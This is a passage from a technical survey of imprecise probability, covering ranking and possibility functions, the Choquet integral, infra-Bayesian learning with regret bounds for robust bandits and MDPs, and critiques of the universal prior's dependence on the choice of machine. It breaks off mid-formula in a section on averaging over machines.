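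A possibility measure gives each state a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with at least one state at 1. The possibility of a proposition is the highest value among its states, instead of their sum, and its necessity is one minus the possibility of its negation. After one guard's report, "left" has possibility 1 and "right" has 0.1, the same as their plausibilities. A common rule for combining reports takes the smaller value for each state and rescales so that the largest is 1. A second report of "left" then changes nothing, which is sensible if the guards might share a source. If the guards disagree, "left" and "right" both return to possibility 1, and the agent is completely ignorant again.

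Possibility measures are simple but cannot represent Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. For any proposition, either it or its negation must have possibility 1, so no possibility measure can give red both a lower and an upper probability of 1/3. A belief function represents the urn exactly by assigning a mass of 1/3 to red and 2/3 to "black or yellow".

Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking functions in 1988. They grade disbelief in whole numbers, with rank 0 for whatever the agent does not disbelieve. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among its states, and the agent believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0. For B given A, the rank is

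κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

Suppose the first guard's report of "left" gives "right" a rank of 1. Ranks from independent reports add, so a second report of "left" raises the rank of "right" to 2. If the second guard says "right" instead, both sides have rank 1, and subtracting 1 from each returns both to 0, so the agent believes neither.

| Representation | One guard says "left" | Both say "left" | The guards disagree |
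|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and plausibility of "left" | 0.90, 1 | 0.99, 1 | 0.47, 0.53 |
| Possibility of "left" and of "right" | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0.1 | 1, 1 |
| Rank of "left" and of "right" | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, emphasize that ranks represent plain belief, meaning taking something to be true, as well as how firmly it is held. Plain belief is hard to represent with probabilities. Suppose a tiger is equally likely to be behind any of 20 doors, and an agent believes anything with a probability above 0.9. The agent believes of each door that the tiger is not there, although it knows that the tiger is behind one of them. With ranks, an agent that believes A and believes B also believes "A and B", because the rank of "not A or not B" is the smaller of the ranks of "not A" and "not B", which are both positive. But ranks alone provide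 no expected values, so an agent cannot tell from a rank of 1 for "right" whether to risk losing 100 in order to gain 10.

### The Choquet integral

Belief functions and lower probabilities generally do not add up, so the ordinary formula for an expectation does not apply to them. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, replaces it. Let ν be a capacity, a function that gives the impossible event 0, the certain event 1, and never gives a larger event less than a smaller one inside it. For a payoff f that is never negative,

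∫ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

The formula splits the payoff into layers, multiplies the size of each layer by the capacity of receiving at least the amount at its top, and adds the results. Suppose a bet on the 90-ball urn pays $30 for red, $60 for black and nothing for yellow. All 60 non-red balls might be yellow, so the lower probability of receiving at least $30 is 1/3 and the lower probability of receiving $60 is zero. Each layer is $30, so the integral is 30 × 1/3 + 30 × 0 = $10, which is also the bet's lower expectation.

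The two always agree when ν is convex, meaning that for all events A and B

ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B)

The integral then equals the minimum expectation over the core of ν, the credal set of all distributions that give every event at least as much probability as ν does. Every belief function is convex, but the lower probabilities of a credal set need not be. Suppose an agent knows that each of two coins is fair but not how they are linked, so they might always match or always differ. A bet that pays $1 per head has an expected value of $1 however they are linked. The lower probability of at least one head is 1/2, which occurs if the coins always match, and the lower probability of two heads is 0, which occurs if they always differ. The Choquet integral is only $0.50 because it uses a different worst case for each layer of the payoff, although no single link between the coins produces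 both.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* applies the Choquet integral to AIXI. It suggests treating the probability missing from a semimeasure as ignorance about what comes next, instead of as a chance that the agent dies. The semimeasure then defines a credal set, and taking the integral amounts to assuming the worst continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives the same value as assuming that rewards stop, which is how Leike treats missing probability.

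The interpretations give different values if the lowest reward is above zero. In an example from the paper, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step. A risky action gives 2, but each time it is taken there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first step has weight 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. If ending means death, always taking the safe action has value 1, and always taking the risky one has value 2/3. If ending means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, so the risky policy has value 4/3 and is better than the safe one. The paper concedes that viewing a semimeasure as a credal set does not alone justify assuming the worst.

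### The tiger problem with unknown hearing accuracy

Suppose the agent's hearing in the tiger problem has a fixed accuracy, but the agent knows only that it is between 0.6 and 0.85. The other rules stay the same. Opening the safe door gains 10 and opening the tiger's door loses 100, so opening a door has a positive expected payoff only if the agent's belief that the tiger is behind the other door exceeds 10/11, or odds of ten to one.

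At an accuracy of 0.85, each growl changes the odds by a factor of 5.67, so a lead of two growls gives odds of 32 to one, and the agent can open the door. At 0.6, the factor is only 1.5. A lead of five growls gives odds of 7.6 to one and a lead of six gives 11.4 to one, so the agent needs a lead of six.

| Lead of one side over the other | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Expected value of opening the other door |
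|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 to 0.85 | −34.0 to −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.69 to 0.97 | −23.8 to +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.77 to 0.99 | −15.1 to +9.4 |
| 4 | 0.84 to above 0.99 | −8.1 to +9.9 |
| 5 | 0.88 to above 0.99 | −2.8 to +10.0 |
| 6 | 0.92 to above 0.99 | +1.1 to +10.0 |

A cautious agent that opens a door only when the lower expectation is positive waits for a lead of six. If the choice is between opening a door and getting nothing, E-admissibility and maximality permit either option when the lead is two to five.

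A Bayesian agent that gives equal prior weight to accuracies of 0.6 and 0.85 opens a door after three growls in a row from the same side, when its belief reaches 0.92. It needs fewer growls than the cautious agent because their agreement is also evidence that its hearing is good. The cautious agent considers every distribution over the possible accuracies, including the one that is certain the accuracy is 0.6, and no number of growls can change that distribution.

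This caution reduces the agent's reward if its hearing is in fact good. At an accuracy of 0.85, the agent listens 8.6 times on average to reach a lead of six, compared with 2.7 times for a lead of two. After subtracting the penalty for listening, the cautious agent gains about 1.4 per game, while an agent that opens at a lead of two gains about 4.0.

A lead of six is also not the best in the worst case once the agent counts the penalty for listening. At an accuracy of 0.6, reaching that lead takes about 25 acts of listening on average. If the agent must eventually open a door and judges each stopping rule by its lowest expected total for one game, it should stop at a lead of four, which loses 21.5 on average, compared with 24.0 for a lead of six. An agent that knew its accuracy was 0.6 would also do best to stop at four.

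## Infra-Bayesianism and learning from partial hypotheses

The cautious agent in the last example starts with a range for its hearing accuracy, and nothing it hears can narrow that range. It could instead treat several credal sets as rival hypotheses and use its experience to find a policy that suits a true one. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent can do this. Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy proposed it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

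Infra-Bayesianism starts from the problem that an agent usually cannot describe its world completely. If the world is harder to compute than the agent's own reasoning, no hypothesis the agent can work with will match it exactly. A partial description may still be simple and true. For example, "every second bit is 0" is true of many sequences whose other bits no program can predict. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every second bit is 0, with no restriction on the other bits. This set is closed and convex, so it is a credal set.

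In the tiger problem, a partial hypothesis might fix the agent's hearing accuracy at 85% and leave the tiger's position to the host, who may follow any rule, including one that responds to earlier games. A Bayesian would need a prior over the host's habits. An infra-Bayesian agent imagines that an adversary makes the host's choices and picks the policy with the highest lower expectation. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects around it fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people, whose behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them.

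This decision rule is the maxmin rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms. Infra-Bayesianism adds a new way to update a set of distributions. It also provides guarantees for an agent that must learn which sets are true.

### Keeping the value of excluded branches

Conditioning every distribution in a credal set on the evidence can make an agent abandon its plan. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent that cannot randomize sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in and assigns them no probabilities. In Copy, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

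| Policy | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore plans to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin then lands heads. Once the agent conditions on this, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". It now ignores what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which was worth 0.5 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

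Infra-Bayesianism keeps this information in an affine measure, a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, and neither number is negative. If f gives each complete history a return between 0 and 1, the affine measure values f at

λ · E_μ[f] + b

An infradistribution is a set of affine measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest of their values:

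L(f) = min over (λμ, b) in the set of ( λ · E_μ[f] + b )

The set must also be closed, convex and normalized, where normalized means that L assigns 0 to a constant return of 0 and 1 to a constant return of 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale factor is 1 and every offset is 0. The full definition also allows measures with negative parts, which simplify the proofs but never change a lower expectation.

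To update, let I be 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for all others, and let g be the return that the agent's plan would have earned in the excluded histories. Each affine measure changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → ( λμ · I, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − I) · g] )

The update deletes the probability of the excluded histories and moves their value into the offset.

Suppose an agent is sure that a coin is fair and has already fixed a return of 0.8 if it lands tails. It starts with a scale factor of 1 and an offset of 0. Seeing heads leaves a measure of 0.5 on heads and adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the offset. If the agent's return after heads is x, the value is 0.5x + 0.4, the same as before the toss. The agent then renormalizes by subtracting 0.4, the value of a zero return, and dividing by the difference between the values of a return of 1 and a return of 0, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This removes the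 offset and leaves x, the same result as Bayes' rule gives.

With more than one affine measure, the offsets can differ, and renormalizing does not remove the difference. After heads in the naming game, Copy has an offset of 0.5 and Reverse Heads an offset of 0.25. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, as in the table. The agent still prefers "tails" because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for "heads". Renormalization lowers the worst case for "heads" to 0 and leaves the one for "tails" at 0.5, so the preference does not change.

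Each scale factor measures how well its distribution predicted the evidence. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, their scale factors are 0.5 and 0.01. Without offsets, the distribution that predicted badly would usually have the smaller value and so, perversely, determine the worst case. Suppose the excluded branches were worth 0.6 under both distributions, so that the offsets are 0.3 and 0.594. The value under the bad predictor is then always close to 0.6. If both distributions give the same expected return from here on, the good predictor determines the minimum when that return is below 0.6.

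This consistency requires the infra-Bayesian update to use g, so the agent must know how much it would have valued things that did not happen, whereas a Bayesian can update without knowing what it wants. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same initial beliefs and evidence can end up with different beliefs because they have different goals. Infra-Bayesian updating therefore gives up part of the separation between belief and desire in Savage's theory.

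### Two kinds of mixture

An infra-Bayesian agent can still assign prior weights to its hypotheses where it has grounds for them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* distinguishes a classical mixture, which takes a weighted average of the hypotheses' lower expectations, from a Knightian mixture, which has no weights and takes the worst case over all the hypotheses.

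The difference between Knightian and classical mixtures matters when a hypothesis allows any outcome. Suppose that under one hypothesis, a slot machine pays 0.7 on average and declining to play pays 0.5. A second hypothesis puts no restriction on either payoff, so both options have a lower expectation of 0. In a Knightian mixture, both options are worth 0 and the agent has no reason to play. In a classical mixture that gives the second hypothesis a weight of 0.05, playing is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and declining is worth 0.475, so the agent plays.

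In a classical mixture, a hypothesis that gives every policy the same worst case adds the same amount to each policy's value, so it does not affect the agent's choice. This is a good answer to the worry that the most pessimistic hypothesis will always dictate what the agent does. However, a hypothesis in which caution brings a large benefit still influences the choice in proportion to its weight.

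The same paper describes a working agent for repeated decisions in which only what the agent has learned carries over between rounds, and reports tests on bandits and Newcomb's problem. An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many affine measures, but the agent stores only the corners of the set, because the minimum always occurs at a corner. The update before renormalization is linear and never creates a new corner, so the list of corners does not grow as the agent learns.

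### Regret against a guarantee

How well should an agent do if it knows only part of the truth? Appel and Kosoy compare it with the best guarantee available to someone who knows a true partial hypothesis. On each round, the agent takes an action a, sees an outcome o and receives a reward r(a, o). A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(a) to each action. An environment is consistent with h if it always draws the outcome from some distribution in h(a), and its choice of distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far. The maximin value of h is

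V(h) = max over a of min over p in h(a) of E_p[r(a, o)]

and the agent's regret against h over T rounds is

T · V(h) − E[r₁ + … + r_T]

in the worst environment consistent with h. An "action" may be a whole policy for one episode, in which case the "outcome" is everything the agent sees during that episode.

In the tiger problem with 85% hearing and an unpredictable host, where each game counts as one round, the best guarantee comes from listening until one side leads by three growls. This earns about 5.2 per game wherever the host puts the tiger. (Stopping at a lead of two earns less per game but takes fewer steps, so it is better for an agent that counts reward per step.) If the host puts the tiger on the left every time, opening the right-hand door at once earns 10 per game. An agent that keeps earning 5.2 has no regret against the hypothesis, although it earns 4.8 less per game than the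 best policy in hindsight.

Researchers who study learning against an adversary usually measure regret against the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker maximin benchmark because an earlier theorem describes a family of problems in which this regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, suppose that an episode has 20 steps with two actions at each step, that the agent sees the same thing throughout, and that the adversary gives a reward of 1 at the end if all 20 actions match a fixed secret sequence, and 0 otherwise. There are about a million sequences, so an agent that tries them in turn needs about half a million episodes on average to find the right one, while the best policy in hindsight gets 1 in each of them. If the agent's hypothesis puts no restriction on the reward, its maximin value is 0, because the hypothesis allows an adversary that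 never gives a reward. The agent therefore has no regret against the maximin benchmark while it searches.

The benchmark is lower and so easier to reach, which means a regret bound is only as valuable as the guarantees in the hypothesis class. Partial hypotheses can partly offset this because several may be true at once. If one true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.6 per round and another guarantees 0.7, an agent with low regret against both must earn about 0.7 on average. Some hypothesis in the class still has to be true, but it no longer has to describe the whole environment.

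### How fast an agent can learn

In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy studied the simplest case, which she called imprecise bandits and later papers call robust bandits. An ordinary bandit problem is a choice among slot machines, or "arms", each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. In a robust bandit problem, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it on every round. When linear equations define the credal sets, Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its regret bound also grows with the square of the hypothesis class's dimension, which Appel and Kosoy improved to linear growth.

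Appel and Kosoy also asked what determines the rate of learning in general. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers had developed for hypotheses that are single distributions. The idea is that on every round an agent should either earn a good reward or learn something. Let M be the agent's current forecast of the outcome of each action. In a simplified form, the coefficient is

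dec(ε) = min over p of max over h of ( V(h) − E_p[reward that M forecasts] )

where p is a distribution over actions, and h ranges over the hypotheses whose average squared distance from M is at most ε². If these hypotheses are nearly indistinguishable from the forecast, the agent's actions will teach it little about which is true, so it needs to do well under all of them.

The distance has to be lopsided when hypotheses are sets. A forecast that an arm pays exactly 0.8 fits the hypothesis that it pays at least 0.7, so the distance from the forecast to the hypothesis is zero, although the hypothesis allows many other forecasts. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure how far the forecast lies outside the credal set. They also replace the sharp cutoff at ε² with a gradual one, because their proof otherwise gave no guarantee for hypotheses just beyond it. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared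 distance can still count with half weight. With this version of the coefficient, their algorithm's regret is at most

2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β bounds the total inaccuracy of the forecasts, α bounds the total amount by which they overestimate the reward, and δ is the probability that either bound fails. A separate α is necessary because a forecast can be accurate by the lopsided measure and still be too optimistic. If the arm yields 0.8 and the agent keeps forecasting 0.9, its forecasts agree perfectly with the true hypothesis "at least 0.7", but it receives less reward than it expects.

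Appel and Kosoy simulate a prediction market to produce good forecasts. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds lie outside the credal set of a true hypothesis, its bettor makes a profit on average. But no bettor's wealth can exceed the market's total, so the odds cannot be badly wrong for long. One more bettor, who always bets on lower rewards than the odds imply, keeps the forecasts from being too optimistic. With N hypotheses, β is ln(2N/δ), which is close to the bound for a Bayesian mixture. For 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, β is about 12. The bound on α grows like √T.

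If accurate forecasts are possible, the coefficient shows which problems an agent can learn at all, in the sense that its regret grows like some power of T below one. It does not determine the exact rate of learning. For example, if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to √ε, the upper bound on regret grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound only like T^(1/2), ignoring estimation error.

### Learning in episodes

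The most substantial application in Appel and Kosoy is to robust MDPs with a finite table of states and actions. A robust MDP is an MDP in which each state and action has a set of possible transition distributions, and an adversary chooses from the set at each step. The agent plays T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, and knows none of the sets in advance. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order

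H · √(S³AT)

The best earlier bound was of order H² · (SAT²)^(1/3), which grows like T^(2/3). One of its two factors of H comes from a different convention about the size of rewards. Increasing the number of episodes from ten thousand to a million multiplies the new bound by 10 and the earlier one by about 22.

But the new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only in long runs. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds cross when T reaches S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also too slow to use, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order √T in this setting. An earlier polynomial-time algorithm achieves that rate, but it assumes that the agent can see which move the adversary made. Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural,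 since the adversary only stands for whatever the agent cannot model.

Part of their proof illustrates the use of partial hypotheses well. For every robust MDP in the class, there is a simpler hypothesis that assigns one recommended action to each state at each step, puts a single linear inequality on the results of that action, and leaves the results of all other actions unrestricted. Low regret against the simpler hypothesis implies low regret against the original. The agent therefore only needs to learn enough about the other actions to find a good guarantee.

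### The ellipsoid learner

Kosoy and Pathak (October 2026) found a class of robust bandits that an agent can learn in polynomial time. In this class, an arm x and an outcome y are both points in a ball, the reward is linear in x and y, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome. For instance, if an arm is a dial setting and an outcome is a pair of readings, a hypothesis could fix the average of the first reading at half the dial setting and leave the second reading to the adversary.

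The vectors (1, x, y) that satisfy the true equations form a flat subspace. The learner approximates the part of it that it has seen by an ellipsoid, which starts as a ball too small to contain any vector of this form. It then repeats four steps:

1. For each arm x, it treats an average outcome y as possible if (1, x, y) lies inside the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no possible outcome, it chooses that arm in order to learn about it. Otherwise, it chooses the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the possible outcomes.
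3. It plays the chosen arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

The learner is optimistic because it considers only the kinds of bad outcomes it has already encountered. If the adversary never uses some direction that the true equations allow, the learner never discovers that direction, but this does not harm its performance.

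Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them. A block of n rounds that ends in an enlargement can add up to about n to the regret. In any other block, the average outcome is one the learner had allowed for, so the learner's reward per round falls short of the maximin value by at most about 1/√n, the size of the noise in an average of n outcomes. The total regret is therefore about n + T/√n, ignoring logarithms. The best choice is n = T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3).

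A refinement reduces the regret from T^(2/3) to √T. The learner considers all outcomes, rather than ruling out those outside the ellipsoid, but adds a penalty to the reward of those far from what it has seen. It also checks the average after every round and ends the block once there is strong enough evidence that the ellipsoid is wrong, so a very surprising arm may need only a few rounds. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret falls from about 10,000 to about 1,000. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case in which no learner can beat √T, so the rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model they supplied with their notes.

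The hardest computation is choosing the arm, because it requires maximizing a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the minimum into a maximum. This leaves a single maximization with quadratic constraints, which a known algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

Any of three small changes to the class makes learning NP-hard: letting the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, letting the arms fill a general polytope, or letting the equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters. Computer scientists regard NP-hardness as strong evidence that no polynomial-time method exists. In these cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which that task is easy but learning is still hard. The simplex result is the most discouraging because the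 probabilities of a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so the tractable class excludes one of the most natural ways to describe an environment.

### Robust MDPs and hidden states

Work on robust MDPs is older than infra-Bayesianism. If the agent knows the set P(s, a) of possible transition distributions for each state and action, and the adversary can choose from each set separately, it can plan with a modified Bellman equation:

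V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Most research on learning in robust MDPs assumes that each uncertainty set is a ball around one central distribution, and that the agent trains in the central model before facing the adversary. This suits a robot that practises in a good simulator and then has to cope with small differences in the real world. Appel and Kosoy instead allow any closed convex set and require the agent to learn from the adversarial environment itself.

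A robust POMDP adds hidden states, and the adversary may also choose how the agent's observations depend on them. Suppose the accuracy of the agent's hearing in the tiger problem can vary between 0.6 and 0.85 from one growl to the next. If the accuracy were fixed, hearing one growl on each side would return the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.5, but here that belief could be anything from 0.21 to 0.79. The agent can no longer rely on the difference between the number of growls on each side and has to track a set of belief states. If it conditions each of them separately, it can fall into the same inconsistency as in the naming game.

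The infra-Bayesian update works under partial observability because affine measures are defined over histories and do not require the agent to see states. Appel and Kosoy's general regret bound also applies, since the outcome of an episode can be a sequence of partial observations. But getting a rate from the bound requires working out the decision-estimation coefficient and the estimation error for the class in question, and their result for robust MDPs assumes that the agent sees the state at every step. In the robust bandits of Kosoy and Pathak, the adversary may have a hidden memory, but the learner's regret is measured only against guarantees that hold on every round, regardless of that memory.

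A cruder argument covers short episodes with hidden states. Kosoy and Pathak note that a robust bandit problem with finitely many arms reduces to an adversarial bandit problem, for which a standard algorithm has regret of order √(KT) with K arms over T rounds. An agent with finitely many actions and observations has finitely many deterministic policies for an episode, so it can treat each policy as an arm. With two actions, two observations and five steps, a policy specifies an action for each of 31 possible situations, so there are about two billion policies. The average regret tends to zero, but the bound guarantees nothing useful until the agent has played billions of episodes.

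## Whether any prior is neutral

A Bayesian mixture depends on its prior weights, and an infra-Bayesian learner has only the guarantees in its hypothesis class. Advocates of the universal prior claim that it avoids such arbitrary choices because it includes every computable hypothesis and favors some over others only for their simplicity. But it measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the choice of universal machine, and there are infinitely many of these.

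### What the choice of machine can change

Advocates usually answer with the invariance theorem. One universal machine U can run programs written for another, V, if it first reads an interpreter for them. If the interpreter is c bits long, then for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c and M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x)

The subscripts show which machine defines the complexity and the prior. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. If the shortest program for x on V is a million bits long, a 1,000-bit interpreter adds at most 0.1% to the complexity of x on U. But if x is a few bits long, the constant can determine what the agent predicts next.

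Suppose an agent has seen eight zeros. On the toy machine with three kinds of program, the odds are 129 to 1 that the next bit is another zero. A new machine could run the toy machine's programs only if its first input bit is 1. If the first bit is 0, it writes eight zeros and a one, then copies the rest of its input. The new machine can still run every old program with one extra bit, but the odds are now 8 to 1 that the next bit is a one. If the old programs must instead follow ten 1s, and every other opening produces eight zeros and a one, those odds rise to about 8,000 to 1. The same construction works on a universal machine, for any finite string and any continuation.

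In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth calls machines like this "gruesome", after a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An object is grue if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for the next one. The first hypothesis seems simpler because English has a word for green. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", a definition of "green" would have to mention whether anyone had observed the object. Likewise, a program's length depends on the machine's basic operations.

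The fair coin that supplies the machine's input doesn't make the prior neutral either. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that a biased coin would produce the same family of universal priors. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of 0.35, and an equally long program of ten 0s has a probability of one in ten billion. Any universal prior can therefore also be described using a biased coin, in which case shorter programs are not always more probable.

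### Whether more data removes the difference

Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string there is a machine that makes it simple, but consider such machines pathological. They propose using only "natural" machines, perhaps those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. This would exclude a machine with a long, complex string built into it, since its interpreter would have to contain the string. But they admit there is no agreed reference machine and that looking for the most natural one is circular. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) calls identifying natural machines the most important open problem in the theory of universal induction, and probably the hardest.

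Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. This is right if one fixes two machines before collecting data. By the invariance theorem, each machine's prior dominates the other's, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem the two priors, once normalized, merge with probability one. The choice of machine also adds at most c ln 2 to the bound on total squared error, or 6.9 for the machine whose old programs follow ten 1s. If the ninth bit turns out to be zero, that machine's special programs are ruled out, and it then makes the same predictions as the toy machine.

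The argument fails if one instead fixes the data first and then chooses the machine. Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two universal priors give to a particular sequence can differ by any ratio, however long the sequence is. However much data there is, some machines will still yield priors that give different predictions for the next bit.

Rathmanner and Hutter also reply that an agent never really starts with a short sequence. It can put its background knowledge y in front of the new data x and predict how yx continues. If y contains all of science, yx is always long, and a machine with yx built into it would not be natural.

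But a machine can make a different prediction about what follows y without containing y. Reversing every output bit after the nth turns an ordinary universal machine into another universal machine. Both machines give every string of up to n bits the same probability, but they make opposite predictions about the next bit. If yx is about a billion bits long, specifying n takes about 40 bits, and the rule for reversing bits adds a fixed amount. So two machines can have short interpreters for each other and assign the same probability to the whole of science, yet make different predictions about the next observation.

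The invariance theorem does limit the harm. Forty extra bits add at most 28 to the bound on total squared error, and the reversing rule adds a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter can therefore say that machines with short interpreters for each other will make similar predictions most of the time if the source is computable. But, as in Goodman's puzzle, they cannot say that any particular prediction is independent of the machine unless they have another reason to reject a machine that reverses its output.

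### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam, criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction, raised a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. He required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

The proof takes the construction used to show that M is uncomputable and applies it to an arbitrary computable predictor. At each step, a program calculates the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 as the next bit. If this is below one half, the program writes a 1, and otherwise it writes a 0. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. After 1,000 bits, its total logarithmic loss is at least 1,000 ln 2, or about 693, while a predictor that ran the same program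 would have no loss.

The construction produces the very simple sequence 0101… when applied to Laplace's rule of succession, because the rule's successive probabilities for a 1 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. An agent that keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1 can learn this pattern, but the construction defeats that agent with the sequence 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever. Adding the new sequence to the agent's hypotheses would produce another computable predictor, which some other computable sequence would defeat.

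The universal prior M detects every computable pattern, but only because it is not computable itself. Sterkenburg compares the theory's use of semimeasures to the use of functions that are undefined for some inputs. No program can list every computable function that is defined for all inputs, and no others, because adding one to the nth function's value at n would define a computable function missing from the list. This argument fails if the list may include functions that are undefined for some inputs, because the nth function may have no value at n. Semimeasures avoid the problem in a similar way, but M's predictions are harder to compute than M itself, so Putnam's two requirements still conflict.

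Sterkenburg uses an idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach to consider whether one can avoid assuming that nature is computable. Reichenbach argued that even if nobody can prove that induction will succeed, one may be able to prove that it succeeds whenever any method does. A mixture of all computable predictors seems to meet this standard, since its guarantee about total logarithmic loss holds on every sequence, computable or not. If people can use only computable methods, the guarantee covers every method they could use.

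However, the mixture is not computable, so people could not use it as a method. Including predictors that a program can approach in the limit doesn't help, because for each one, a version of Putnam's construction produces a sequence of the same kind that it fails to predict. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists, which seems right if a method must be something an agent can follow. Someone who wants only an ideal can drop the computability requirement, but must then explain how the ideal guides agents that cannot follow it.

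### Neth's dilemma

Advocates of the universal prior respond to its machine-dependence by noting that priors based on different machines converge, and to its uncomputability by proposing computable approximations. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers, because the approximations need not converge. Putnam's argument shows that every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case they are not absolutely continuous with respect to each other and the Blackwell-Dubins convergence theorem does not apply.

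Two simple computable predictors illustrate how this can happen. The first uses Laplace's rule. The second gives Laplace's rule a weight of 0.99 and the hypothesis that the bits will alternate forever, starting with 0, a weight of 0.01. After the sequence 0101010101, the first assigns a probability of 0.5 to the next bit being 0, while the second assigns 0.98. As the alternation continues, the second predictor's probability that it will never end approaches 1, while the first's remains 0, so the same evidence moves them towards the greatest possible disagreement.

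Neth cites a general result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. A distribution that is not absolutely continuous with respect to another assigns positive probability to the two polarizing in this way. In the example, the second predictor initially assigns this outcome a probability of 0.01.

An advocate of the theory might accept only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. These would converge, but each rules out some computable sequence, which the others would have to rule out too. The theory would then rest on a stronger assumption than computability, and whoever selected the approximations would have chosen that assumption.

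Neth also considers an agent that adopts the uncomputable prior itself and uses approximations only to calculate what it believes. Such an agent, if possible, would avoid the dilemma because the approximations are not its beliefs. But Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, because everything it does follows from some computable process. The doubt is reasonable, but it depends on what it takes for an agent to have a particular prior, which Neth leaves open.

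One could also give up guaranteed convergence and defend approximations by their finite loss bounds. An approximation that mixes a million hypotheses still does nearly as well as the best of them. This is a good reason to use the approximation, but the same reason applies to any mixture with a rich set of hypotheses. Sterkenburg adds that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to the universal prior on some machine, since one can choose a machine on which that predictor is the only program to run within the time allowed. The advice to approximate the universal prior therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses a machine and a method of approximation.

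Neth's dilemma is a problem for the claim that the universal prior provides a neutral starting point that real agents can use. Subjective Bayesians can accept the dilemma, because they hold that a prior expresses an agent's own assumptions and that the agent's inferences are justified only relative to those assumptions.

### Averaging over machines

If no machine is special, an agent might average over all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies such an average:

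P(x) = Σ H(U) · M_U(x)

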